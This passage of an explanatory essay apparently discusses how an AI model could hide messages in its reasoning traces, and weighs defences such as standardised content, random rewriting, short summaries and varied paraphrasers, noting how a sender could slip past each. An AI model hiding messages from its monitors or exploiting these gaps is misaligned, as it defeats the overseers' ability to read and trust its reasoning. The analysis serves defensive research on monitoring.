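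The second example is a device called the pump, which passes messages to a more secure system and returns acknowledgements. A spy could signal through the timing of the acknowledgements, so the pump adds random delays based on how quickly the secure system has been responding. The delays do little harm when both sides work at similar speeds, because the users need the acknowledgement but not its exact timing. In the database, the votes carry the spy's signal and also decide what happens to the update, so noise that disrupts the signal also disrupts the update.

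In a reasoning trace, wording is usually more like the timing, and content is like the votes.

**Standard content** reduces the number of free choices, the factor that changed the estimate most. If a rule about which examples and methods to use removed 19 of every 20 free choices, the 1,000 bits in the trace would fall to 50. But someone has to know the standard choice, which is feasible for a school maths problem or a common programming task. It is much harder in research, where a long trace is most likely to be useful and its main purpose may be to find an unusual idea.

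**Randomised rewriting** replaces the sender's choice with one that doesn't depend on it. For example, shuffling a list of ten unrelated points removes up to 21.8 bits, because the points can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. But shuffling damages the text if the order mattered. A fixed rule such as alphabetical order would remove just as much, because it would produce the same list whatever order the sender chose.

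**Shorter summaries** leave less text to carry a hidden message. If the defender replaces the 400 KB trace with a 4 KB summary, the rate of 3 bits per KB gives 12 bits instead of 1,200. But the summary could have about 2,400 bits of entropy, so its length alone doesn't guarantee that the hidden message is limited to about 12 bits. A sender who can predict which points the summariser will keep can put the message in those points. The guarantee is strong only when the summary contains very little information. A report limited to one of four verdicts can carry at most 2 bits, however long the trace was, but a model can't continue a difficult calculation from a verdict.

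**A different rewriting model** protects against a sender that has adapted to one paraphraser's habits. A developer could also choose at random among several models, so that a code would have to survive all of them. But training the sender with all of these paraphrasers in place might favour messages hidden in the content, because those would still work. The developer would also need several models that can rewrite difficult reasoning well, and would have to check each for errors, since one mistake could spoil the rest of the trace.
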